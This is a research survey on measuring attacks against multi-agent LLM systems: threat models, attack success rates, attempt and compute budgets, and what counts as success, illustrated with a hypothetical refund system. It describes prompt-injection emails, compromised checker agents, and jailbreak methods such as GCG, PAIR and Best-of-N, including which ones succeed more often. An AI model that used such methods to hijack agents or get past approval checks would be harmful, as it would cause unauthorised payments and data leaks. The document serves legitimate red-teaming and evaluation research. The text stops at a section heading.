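# Measuring attacks on multi-agent LLM systems: success rates, baselines, generalisation and evolving attackers

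## Background: multi-agent systems, red teaming and the claim that one attack is better

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which two or more agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), work together on a task and pass each other results. Businesses have begun to use such systems for programming, finance and customer service. Security researchers test these systems by attacking them, and when they publish a new attack, they usually report that it succeeds more often than older ones. The higher success rate is their main evidence that the new attack is better, but it is often weaker evidence than it looks.

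### Agents that work together

A language model by itself only produces text. It can act when the software around it offers tools, such as a database search or a payment service. The model writes a call to the tool, and the software executes the call and returns the result to the model. Authors disagree about how much of this a system needs to count as an "agent". Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, uses a minimal definition: any component that takes a prompt and returns a response. Others require tools, planning or some control over the order of events.

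Whether a system counts as multi-agent depends on interaction between its participants, regardless of how many models it uses. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a "systematisation of knowledge" that surveys 197 works on the security of these systems, requires at least two participants that can be addressed separately and that influence each other's output by sending messages, writing to a shared store, making joint decisions or handing over tasks. Both participants may run on the same model. A program that samples a model ten times and keeps the best answer is still one agent, and so is a pipeline that plans, criticises and verifies inside a single participant. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It defines a single-agent system as one with a single loop of perceiving, planning and acting, under one model instance,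 however much that instance reflects on its own work.

A retailer's clerks might request refunds through a system of four agents. The orchestrator receives each request, splits it up and sends the parts to the other agents. A records checker reads the purchase history and the customer's emails and reports what the customer paid. A policy checker compares the refund with the company's limits and looks for the approvals that large sums need. Only the payment agent can move money. It pays when the orchestrator tells it to, which should happen only after both checkers have cleared the request. For example, when a clerk requests an $80 refund for a broken kettle and both checkers clear it, the payment agent sends $80.

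Researchers have built larger versions of this arrangement. In *MAStrike*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built simulated systems for finance, software engineering and customer relations. The customer-relations system has about two dozen agents under a main orchestrator. One branch gathers context such as past payments, another checks ownership, privacy and financial policy, and a third issues refunds or sends invoices if the other two raise no objection. Each specialist has only the tools for its role, so the agent that checks refund limits can read transactions but cannot pay anyone. Central control is also common in practice. Weber reports that designs in which a central agent hands work to specialists were the most common among published case studies of deployed systems on one framework platform. Weber also reports that the coding agents of four major providers all delegate to subagents.

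Three properties of such systems matter to an attacker. Topology is which agents can send messages to which others. The refund system is a star with the orchestrator at its centre. It would be a chain if each agent passed the request to the next, and a mesh if every agent could write to every other. Shared memory is any store that several agents read and write, such as a case file for each refund. A false entry in the file can influence an agent that opens it long after the message that caused it has gone. Delegation means handing over a task together with the authority to carry it out. When the orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay, the security of the system depends on whether the payment stays within the purpose and the sum that the clerk's request and the approvals covered.

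### Where an attacker can start

Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions, which look like this in the refund system.

| Starting position | What the attacker controls | Example in the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| External | Content or services outside the system | A customer plants instructions in an email that the records checker will read |
| User | An authorised way of using the system | A clerk, or a thief with a clerk's password, types a dishonest request |
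| Member | One or more participating agents | Someone dictates what the policy checker reports |
| Infrastructure | Shared components, such as the coordinator, the message router, the memory store or the monitoring | Someone edits the case file directly, or takes over the orchestrator |

The orchestrator falls under infrastructure even though it is itself an agent, because everything else passes through it.

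Two attackers in the same position, each controlling one member agent, may differ in whether they can alter other agents' messages, write to memory or reach a tool. Researchers therefore state a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, position, knowledge, access and resources. Two attack papers from 2026 use very different threat models. *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker in the user position who, at test time, can only send queries and read final answers, and who knows at most the target agent's name or general function. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every agent's role, sees the messages between agents, and controls up to a fixed number of member agents, though never the one that holds the sensitive tool. In the refund system, Xu and colleagues' attacker would start with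 control of one or both checkers, while Jia and colleagues' attacker would start by typing queries at the clerk's keyboard.

### Red teaming, with and without a rate

Red teaming means testing a system's security and safety "by methodically probing it as an adversary would" (*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, 2024). The practice began in military war games and passed through cybersecurity before it reached AI (*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology officially defines it, in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, frequently under controlled conditions and with its developers taking part. This definition does not mention an adversary. In practice, people use the term even more loosely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveyed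 industry cases and the research literature and found no settled view of what the term covers or how it relates to the older practice in cybersecurity. Microsoft's red team also plays the part of ordinary users who run into failures by accident, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

People use the term "red teaming" for two different jobs. One is a search for examples of failure. If a tester finds a single customer email that leads the refund system to pay out $5,000 against policy, the company has something to fix, and it doesn't need a success rate to know that the failure is real. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming a type of "existence proof". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies the evidence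 it provides. If the testing procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, one reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of that failure by 1/ε, which is 20 when ε is 5%. A run without failures barely changes those odds if the failure is rare, however long the run is.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a tester who finds a prompt that elicits a harmful response may still not know how likely that prompt, or one like it, is to do so again. Finding out means running many tests and counting the results, which is the other job of red teaming, measurement. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for this job, with 300 adversarial cases of six attack types and 100 harmless tasks. It assesses ten language models and three ways of arranging the agents. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish such benchmarking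 from red teaming. Benchmarks make it easy to compare models on common data, while red teaming takes more human effort and can turn up kinds of harm that no dataset yet contains. Much automated red teaming now falls between the two, since one program generates the attacks and another scores them.

A count supports some conclusions well and others hardly at all. Kaur works through the case of a test with no failures. Suppose the question is whether a system fails at rate *p* or at half that rate, and the tests are roughly independent. Then *n* tests without a failure multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by

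((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ.

With 520 tests and *p* at 1 in 100, this is about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, it is 0.77, which is close to no evidence. Kaur also warns against treating a failure rate as a property of the model. The rate also depends on the testing procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling, so it can change even when the model stays the same.

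### Attack methods, judges and success rates

An attack is a single attempt, such as one email to the retailer. An attack method is a procedure for producing attacks, which could be a set of templates, a search program, or a language model trained to write an email for whatever refund the attacker wants. Papers that claim progress nearly always claim it for a method, although researchers can observe only the outcomes of individual attacks.

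A judge decides whether each attack worked, taking the system's response and returning 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another language model. Xu and colleagues use a judge that inspects the simulated environment to see whether the forbidden action took place. Jia and colleagues, whose attacks try to extract an agent's hidden instructions, give the true instructions and the system's output to GPT-4o, which decides whether the attack succeeded. The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which an attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge built on ChatGPT.

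The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of the judge's verdicts:

ASR = (number of goals that the judge marks as met) / (number of goals tried).

The name is slightly misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues remark, because the rate counts goals, not attacks. In the refund system, a goal would be one forbidden payment. Suppose a researcher lists 20 of them and runs the method on each, and the judge finds that the money went out in 13 cases. The ASR is then 65%, whether the method made one attempt at each payment or fifty.

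### When 65% beats 40%

Recent claims that one attack is better rest on large differences in success rate. Jia and colleagues tested their method on seven types of agent behind a coordinator and report success rates between 62% and 89%. The strongest of three earlier methods, all designed for single models, scored between 14% and 28%, and the other two never exceeded 11%. One reason is that the attacks often didn't reach the intended agent. The coordinator chooses which agent sees a query and may rewrite it, and with the two weakest methods it chose the intended agent in at most 36% of cases. Xu and colleagues, who controlled two member agents, report a 61.8% success rate on a system running Claude Opus 4.7, where none of four earlier methods exceeded 1%. These results can't be used to rank the two new methods, because one rate counts leaks of hidden instructions and the other counts forbidden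 actions that took place. Yang and colleagues found that "attack success rate" routinely refers to different events across the benchmarks they audited.

A comparison within a single paper looks safer because the same researchers ran both methods. In an invented example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a new method A scores 65% and an existing method B scores 40% on the same system. What would have to be true for A to be the better method?

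Their answer begins with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. That difference is a fact about those patients. Saying that the treatment would help other patients is an inference, which needs at least a statistical test. Calling the treatment superior is an evaluation, which also depends on whether three-year survival is the right measure when side effects and cost matter too. The comparison would be unfair if the researchers had measured survival after two years on the new treatment and after three years on the old. Chouldechova and colleagues contend that such mismatches, which a competent medical study would avoid, are common in red teaming. Comparing attacks also involves more than success rates. A method that reaches 65% only when the attacker controls two agents inside the system may worry the retailer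 less than one that reaches 40% with an ordinary customer's email.

Method A can have the higher percentage without being the better attack, for many reasons. A may have had fifty tries at each forbidden refund and method B only one. The researchers may have counted an order to pay as a success for A, but counted B as successful only if money left the account. B may be an old method that nobody adapted to a system with an orchestrator. A might do just as well against a single agent that holds the payment tool, in which case its score has little to do with the system having several agents. The judge may mistake A's failures for successes more often than B's. The test may have covered only 20 refunds, and 13 successes against 8 is much weaker evidence than 650 against 400 out of 1,000. A's developers may have tuned it on the same refunds used in the test, or on the one model that runs the system,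 and its lead may disappear on other refunds or models. If A keeps changing in response to earlier results, the 65% applies to only one version of it, tested against a defender that may since have changed as well.

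## What an attack success rate estimates, and how the budget changes it

A researcher who tests an attack on 20 forbidden refunds wants to know the probability that the method would succeed on refunds of that kind. That probability is the estimand, and the observed success rate is an estimate of it. Chouldechova and colleagues base their account of red teaming on this distinction, which they take from statistics and from measurement theory in the social sciences. Comparing two success rates is pointless if their estimands describe different things, however large the tests were. Giving one method more attempts than the other is enough to make the estimands differ in this way.

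### The threat model behind the number

In Chouldechova and colleagues' medical trial, the estimand is the three-year survival rate in the wider population of patients. The trial's designers must specify who belongs to that population, what care the patients receive and how long the study follows them. An attack needs a similar specification, which Chouldechova and colleagues call a probabilistic threat model.

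It has three parts. The success criteria are a rule, *s*, that returns 1 for every outcome that is actually undesirable and 0 for the rest. For the refund system, *s* might return 1 whenever money leaves the account in breach of company policy. Researchers usually can't access *s* directly, so they use a judge to approximate it. The goal distribution, *D*, covers everything the attacker might want and how often each goal comes up. A list of 20 forbidden refunds is a sample from *D*. The conditions, *C*, cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, including whether they developed the method on the system under test or another one.

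The researcher must also choose how to combine the verdicts on separate attempts into one verdict per goal. After that choice, the estimand is

α = P(the attack meets goal *g* according to *s*), for *g* drawn at random from *D*, under conditions *C*.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison of rates. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing. The trial with mismatched survival periods fails this requirement, and recruiting more patients would not help. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. A precise definition does not guarantee either one. In their example, someone defines an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A program could measure that perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

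An attack success rate can be invalid because the judge makes errors or because some of the listed goals are not actually forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large 2024 comparison of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Some of the requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged that complying with one would clearly break the provider's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly acceptable. Without any attack, models complied with between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests. Similarly, if five of the 20 "forbidden" refunds in the refund system were within policy, the system would rightly pay all five, and every attack method would start with a success rate of 25%.

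The choice of goals can also distort comparisons between kinds of harm. A system may seem more open to false invoices than to false refunds only because the invoice goals were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues note that current practice has no principled way to equalise difficulty across categories. They would accept the comparison if both sets of goals came from what people ask of a deployed system, because the rates would then describe its behaviour in use.

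### What the conditions must include when there are several agents

A description of the conditions can be short for a chat model, where the attacker sends text and reads the reply. For a multi-agent system, it has to include at least the attacker's position, how many agents the attacker controls and which messages the attacker can see. Yang and colleagues would add how long the attacker's influence persists, and which party and which property the system is meant to protect.

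Published threat models differ on all of these points. *NRT-Bench* (2026) simulates a nuclear control room in which language-model agents play the reactor operators. Its attackers can reach the team only through four entry channels and cannot write to the internal message bus. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) assumes a much stronger attacker, who controls one or more agents, lets them collude and knows how the honest agents responded. It does so to get an upper bound on the threat. It also distinguishes attackers who know which model runs the manager agent from those who don't. Kavathekar and colleagues assume an attacker who knows every agent's role and tools but nothing about the underlying models.

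The number of agents an attacker controls can affect the success rate more than the attack method does. Suppose a payment agent issues a refund only after two checkers approve it, and an honest checker wrongly approves 10% of forbidden refunds. An attacker who controls one checker will succeed about 10% of the time, because the other checker must still approve the refund. An attacker who controls both will succeed nearly always. Two papers could therefore report success rates of 10% and 95% for the same attack method if one tested it with one compromised checker and the other with two.

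A count of compromised agents also needs a total, since two out of four is a different threat from two out of twenty-four. Some systems create new agents while they run, so the total can change. Yang and colleagues point out that for these systems, a claim such as "robust while fewer than a third of agents are malicious" is incomplete until it is defined which agents count as members and how new agents inherit trust.

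### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who compared two jailbreaks on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a string of odd characters to a harmful request and improves the string over 500 steps. Generation Exploitation, the new method, varies the settings that control how the model picks each word. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

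The two numbers estimate different probabilities. For GCG, the researchers took the final string, generated one response and judged it, which gives a one-shot rate. For Generation Exploitation, they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. The result is close to a top-1-of-392 rate, the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the scoring model instead of the judge to pick the response lowered the rate only modestly.

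The advantage of 392 attempts is easy to calculate. If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98, so a model that complies once in a hundred attempts will look almost completely broken. Even with *p* = 0.001 the result is 0.32, about the same as GCG's score from a single response. The scores of 0.89 and 0.31 therefore can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would count a request as a success for GCG if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps succeeded.

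They also reran the experiment to find out whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the 13B chat model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% under nearly all of them. The top-1-of-49 rate rose with temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. At low temperature the model gives much the same answer 49 times, so a second attempt adds little. At high temperature the chance of success fell for many requests, but for others it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero, and with 49 attempts a slight chance is often enough. The average chance of success per attempt hardly moved while the number of requests within reach grew. (On the smaller 7B chat model the one-shot rate did climb more noticeably with temperature.)

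If repetition is so effective, an elaborate attack should have to beat it. The large comparison that supplied the 160 requests gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request, but its baseline was a single attempt with the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain request 50 attempts too, on Llama 2 7B chat at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, give or take four points, and most of the others less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is little evidence that either approach works better. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these percentages don't show how a current model would respond to the same attacks, but comparing one attempt with many is a problem whatever the model.

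Even the term "top-1" is unreliable. Suppose an attacker has five email templates and tries each one once on each of 20 forbidden refunds. The templates work on 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 refunds, and no two templates work on the same refund.

| Way of combining the results | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One template picked at random for each refund | 20% |
| The single best template, used for every refund | 40% |
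| At least one of the five templates works | 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "top-1" for the 40% figure and others use it for the 100% figure. They also found that many papers don't define the term clearly and leave the calculation out of their published code.

Whether to use a one-shot rate or a top-1-of-*K* rate depends partly on how many attempts the attacker can make. A thief who can write to the retailer from fifty addresses, and needs only one payment, has a top-1-of-50 attack. If the first suspicious email makes the retailer freeze the account, the one-shot rate applies. Using a top-1-of-*K* rate also assumes that the attacker can tell which attempt worked. A thief can easily check whether money has arrived in a bank account, but an attacker who wanted instructions for something dangerous would find it much harder to tell which ones are correct.

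### How two attacks change places

Using the same *K* for every attack makes a comparison coherent, but the winner may still depend on which *K* the researcher picks. In an invented example on the refund system, attack A succeeds with probability 0.1 on every forbidden refund, while attack B always succeeds on 10% of them and never on the rest.

| Attempts per refund | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
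| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 10% |

Attacks A and B tie at one attempt because their average chance of success is the same. After that, each retry raises A's success rate but not B's. If B worked on 15% of refunds instead, it would lead at one attempt and trail from the second onwards. For a given average, retries help most when every goal has the same chance of success, and least when the attack always works on some goals and never on the others. Attack B exploits a flaw in the handling of certain refunds, which the retailer can look for and fix. A limit on retries would help more against A.

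Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, observed a reversal of this kind on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that only makes random changes to the text of a request had a lower one-shot rate than a trained attack called ADV-LLM, but was ahead by the fifteenth attempt. To explain such crossings, they assume that each goal has its own fixed probability of success and that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β (this α is unrelated to the estimand above). For a large number of attempts *N*, the success rate is then approximately

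1 − *c* · *N*^(−α), where *c* depends on α and β.

When the parameter α is small, many goals have a success probability close to zero, and extra attempts raise the attack success rate slowly.

Researchers can use the formula to extrapolate from *n* attempts to *N*: the share of goals still unmet after *N* attempts should be the share unmet after *n*, multiplied by (*n*/*N*)^α. If two attacks both have a 40% success rate after 100 attempts, the one with α = 0.4 should reach 76% after 1,000 attempts, and the one with α = 0.1 should reach only 52%. Feng and colleagues report that estimates of this type, made from 100 samples per goal, differed from the true rate at 1,000 attempts by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The method assumes that attempts are independent, so it suits attacks that sample repeatedly, but not attackers that learn from failure.

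Reversals also occur between attacks of very different design. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 jailbreaks using the same number of calls to the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, a method called TAP, in which an attacking model writes variants of a prompt and prunes the weak ones, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls. Best-of-N, which perturbs the text at random, succeeded on 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N had reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. Two papers with correctly matched budgets would have ranked these two attacks differently if one reported only the five-call result and the other only the 100-call result.

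### What to count when one query sets off many calls

He and colleagues count calls to the target because every attack that works only through a model's inputs and outputs must make them, anyone can observe them, and real attackers have a limited supply. Providers restrict how fast a user can send queries and may suspend accounts that look hostile. In a multi-agent system, one attacker query can trigger several model calls, so queries and model calls are separate units. One email to the retailer may lead to six model calls: two by the orchestrator, two by the records checker, one by the policy checker and one by the payment agent. A second email that the policy checker rejects at once may lead to only three.

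A run of the whole system is the natural equivalent of a target call, because it exposes the attacker to detection once. But an attacker who controls the policy checker might send the orchestrator ten different messages in a single run, and a paper that counted only runs would record them as one attempt. Several quantities therefore need to be reported separately, including the number of runs and the number of messages the attacker sends in each.

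| Quantity | In the refund system | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| System runs | Emails or requests that the system processes, up to payment or refusal | Chances for the retailer to notice |
| Attacker's actions per run | Messages that a compromised checker sends | Attempts hidden inside one run |
| Model calls and tokens in the target | Everything the four agents read and write | The cost of running the test |
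| Attacker's compute | Drafting, scoring and discarding emails before sending one | Effort that the retailer never sees |
| Training and tuning | Earlier runs and computing time used to build the method | A fixed cost to spread over later attacks |

Models read and write text in word fragments called tokens, and providers charge by the token. The same tests can cost very different amounts on different targets. In *T-MAP* (2026), which attacks agents equipped with tools, running the target cost from $1.47 with the open model GPT-OSS-120B to $20.51 with Claude Opus 4.6. A budget in dollars would therefore buy fewer attempts against the more expensive model, which could make it look more secure only because it was attacked fewer times.

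*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures every attack in one unit, the total number of arithmetic operations that the target, the attacking model and the judge perform. Its results on the 7B version of Qwen2.5 show that a count of queries can miss large differences in computation. Within ten steps, GCG succeeded on 73% of requests, a rewriting attack called PAIR on 97% and a set of fixed templates on 94%. To reach a 50% success rate, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request, PAIR 39 trillion and the templates 23 trillion. GCG needs so much computation because each of its steps tests 128 candidate strings on the model. PAIR had the highest success rate at ten steps, but the templates reached 50% with about 40% less computation than PAIR.

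He and colleagues object to a single total because nobody outside the provider knows how much computation a closed model uses, and because the components are not interchangeable. A million operations on the attacker's own machine, for example, carry no risk of detection. Their results also support separate counts. An attack called ReNeLLM reached an average success rate of 98.7% with only 3.9 target calls per request, the fewest of any method that varies its attempts, by having an attacking model rewrite the prompt repeatedly before sending it. Best-of-N used 42.5 target calls and no attacking model. Which attack is more practical depends on whether the attacker is short of access or computing power. Separate counts matter even more in multi-agent tests, where the attacker pays for only some of the items in the table. A total is useful to a company planning its own tests, because the company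 pays for everything. *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) offers a workable compromise by reporting total tokens and breaking them down into the attack's controller, the model that carries out its plans, the target and the evaluator.

Training is the easiest part of the budget for a paper to leave out. A method that succeeds within ten queries may have needed thousands to build. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that training its own attacker cost about $20 in model fees, not counting a subscription to a coding assistant. It estimates that attackers trained by reinforcement learning, meaning by trial and reward, typically need many queries to the target during training. For example, 10,000 queries could cost more than $100 on a model such as GPT-5. In *AgenticRed* (2026), one search over ten generations of attack systems cost between $500 and $1,000, nearly all of it for rented processors.

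If building a method costs *F* and each attack then costs *c*, the cost per attack over *M* attacks is *F*/*M* + *c*. A method that costs $1,000 to build and ten cents per attack is more expensive overall than one that costs nothing to build and sixty cents per attack, until the 2,000th attack, when the totals are equal. Papers should therefore report *F* and *c* separately, or at least state *M*. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares attackers on agents at equal compute instead of equal attempts, because each attempt requires a full run of the agent. Its own method needs no training and took 0.6 seconds of processor time per attempt, while three rivals took 2.9 to 14.5 seconds with training included. The ranking is informative, but how far a trained rival falls behind depends on how many attempts its training time is divided among.

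Training queries also affect the risk of detection. If the attacker sent 10,000 of them to the retailer's live system, the retailer had 10,000 chances to notice the attack, but it had none if the attacker practised on a private copy. Researchers should state in the threat model which they assumed.

### Curves instead of single points

Most of these difficulties shrink if researchers report the success rate at every budget up to some maximum, as He and colleagues do. For each number of calls *b*, they plot the share of goals that the attack has met within *b* calls. A reader with a particular threat in mind can then pick the budget that fits it. The same curve also shows the budget needed for a given success rate. *Learning to Coordinate* reports the average number of tokens that each method needs to reach 75% success, and records "not reached" for methods that never do. *Helpful to a Fault*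 (2026) uses survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study time until death or relapse, and treats the first successful attack as the event. Survival analysis accounts for attacks that had not succeeded when testing stopped, since an attack that failed 50 times might have succeeded on the 51st attempt.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reimplements published attacks and runs each one at the budget its inventors chose, because a common budget could push a method away from the conditions it was designed for. It also plots success against tokens per query. This approach is reasonable for reproducing earlier results, but a claim that one attack is better than another needs evidence from a range of budgets. If a method works well only with a large budget, its curve will be low at first and high later, and readers should be able to see both parts.

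To save compute, researchers can run every attack up to the maximum budget and count how many had succeeded at each smaller budget. This gives an accurate curve of success rate against budget for an attack that resamples blindly. But an attacker that plans ahead may behave differently when told it has only three attempts, perhaps by skipping the harmless opening questions and going straight to its strongest attack. *Learning to Coordinate* therefore runs its method separately at each of six budgets, from two to eight million tokens, and fixes the budget at the start of each run. This can take a lot of compute in a multi-agent system, where every attempt is a full run, but three or four separate budgets would still be far more informative than one.

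### Fifteen rounds in *Adaptive Adversaries*

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gives an unusually detailed curve of success rate against budget for attackers that learn as they go. It has 21 scenarios in which a defending model does a job, such as drafting replies to support tickets, while an attacking model controls part of what the defender reads. The attacker has up to 15 rounds per battle and sees its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program. Each round is a new conversation for the defender. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including themselves, with five battles per scenario and pairing, or 945 in total. The defenders were single agents and did not operate real tools, so the results are evidence about budgets in general,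 not about the interaction between agents.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defends | GPT-5.4 defends | Gemini 2.5 Pro defends | All battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

Jain and colleagues' abstract on the ICML website gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, slightly higher than the 7.9% to 16.8% in their full paper. In either version, a test that stopped after one round would have made all three models look almost invulnerable. The success rate was still rising at the fifteenth round, where they stopped to save computation, so 11.4% is not an upper limit. GPT-5.4 looks slightly safer than Opus up to the tenth round and slightly less safe at the fifteenth, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

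Plain repetition can't account for the shape of this curve. If every battle had a fixed probability of success per round, the expected number of new successes would fall each round as the easy cases dropped out. Instead there were 3 successes in the first round and 32 in the next two. Jain and colleagues tested the role of learning directly on three of the scenarios. An attacker that could see its previous attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles. An attacker without that history also had 15 attempts but won none of 36. Against Llama 2, by contrast, 50 blind repetitions came close to the best jailbreak on record. The strength of repetition alone evidently depends on the target and the task, which is a good reason to measure it every time.

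Jain and colleagues obtained the figures for fewer rounds by cutting off the same 15-round battles, so the attackers in the first row were never limited to a single attempt. An attacker built to win in one round might have done better than 0.3%. The full 15 rounds gave the highest success rate but took more rounds per success than a shorter limit would have. The attackers played 13,189 rounds for 108 successes, or about 122 rounds per success. Stopping every battle after three rounds would have produced 35 successes at about 80 rounds each. Later rounds also use more tokens, because the attacker rereads a longer history each time.

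The three attacking models together found between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best of them did alone, but they also had three times as many battles (315 instead of 105). Nobody knows how many more the best attacker would have found in 315 battles, so the gain could come from using different models, from the larger budget, or from both.

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues let some defenders remember the earlier rounds but kept the attacker's instructions the same. The success rate fell from 57% (31 of 54 battles) to 31% (17 of 54). Multi-agent systems often have this kind of memory by design. In the refund system, a rejected request may leave a note in the case file that makes the checkers more suspicious of the next one, or a planted falsehood may survive there and make the next attempt easier. The probability of success within 15 runs is therefore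 a different quantity depending on whether researchers clear the file between attempts.

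## What counts as success when several agents are involved

The success rates of two attacks are not comparable if researchers counted different things, even if the attacks had the same budget. A test of a chat model usually yields one response per attempt, and the judge decides whether that response is harmful. One run of a multi-agent system yields many messages from several agents and may end in an action. Researchers therefore have to choose a unit (a message, an agent or a run), an event that counts as success, and a denominator, which is the set of units over which the rate is calculated.

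### Ten runs, seven rates

Suppose a dishonest customer emails a retailer, falsely claiming that a manager has approved a refund that company policy forbids, and hopes the records checker will accept the claim. A researcher tests this attack on ten forbidden refunds, with one run for each. In every run, the orchestrator writes to the records checker, the policy checker and the payment agent in turn, and each replies, which makes six messages. The orchestrator orders the payment agent either to pay or to close the request. The researcher also submits each refund request once without the email, to see whether the system pays anyway.

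| Run | Email opened | Agents repeating the claim (of 4) | Messages repeating it (of 6) | Payment tool called | Money lost | Paid without the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | 1 | 1 | No | No | No |
| 6 | Yes | 2 | 2 | No | No | No |
| 7 | Yes | 2 | 2 | No | No | No |
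| 8 | Yes | 3 | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 9 | Yes | 3 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Yes | 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |

In run 8 the bank rejected the transfer because the customer's card had expired. The researcher could report any of these figures as the attack success rate:

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which an agent repeats the claim | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Agents that repeat the claim | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
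| Messages that repeat the claim | 18 of 60 | 30% |
| Runs in which the payment agent calls its tool | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Runs that lose money, among those where the email was opened | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Runs that lose money | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Runs that lose money, among refunds that the system refused without the email | 1 of 9 | 11% |

Two of the rates are both 30%, but only by coincidence, since one counts messages and the other counts tool calls.

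A claim about losses should count runs, because rates per message and per agent depend on the size of the system as well as on its security. If the agents exchanged six more harmless messages in each run, the rate per message would fall to 15% while the retailer lost just as much money. If the retailer added sixteen agents that handle other business, the rate per agent would fall from 37.5% to 7.5%. These rates are still useful to someone designing a message filter, who needs to know how many messages carry the false claim, and to someone cleaning up after an attack, who needs to know how many agents repeated it.

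The choice between the tool call and the lost money is harder. The agents failed in the same way in runs 8 and 9, and the retailer lost no money in run 8 only because a card had expired. A paper can easily report both the tool call, which is better for judging the agents, and the lost money, which is better for judging the damage.

The attacker's goal can also change which part of a system looks weakest. *ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,356 test cases, each of which pairs a harmless task with one of 28 attacks on published multi-agent designs. The attacks aim to make the agents carry out foreign instructions (hijacking), spoil their work (disruption) or make them leak secrets (exfiltration). On mathematics tasks with GPT-4o-mini, hijacking succeeded 28% of the time against a design called Self Consistency, disruption 75% and exfiltration 44%. An and colleagues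 also made one agent at a time malicious in CAMEL, another design, running on GPT-4o. The most dangerous agent was the critic for hijacking, the agent that specifies the task for disruption, and the assistant for exfiltration, a difference that an average over the three goals would hide.

### Cases the system would have failed anyway

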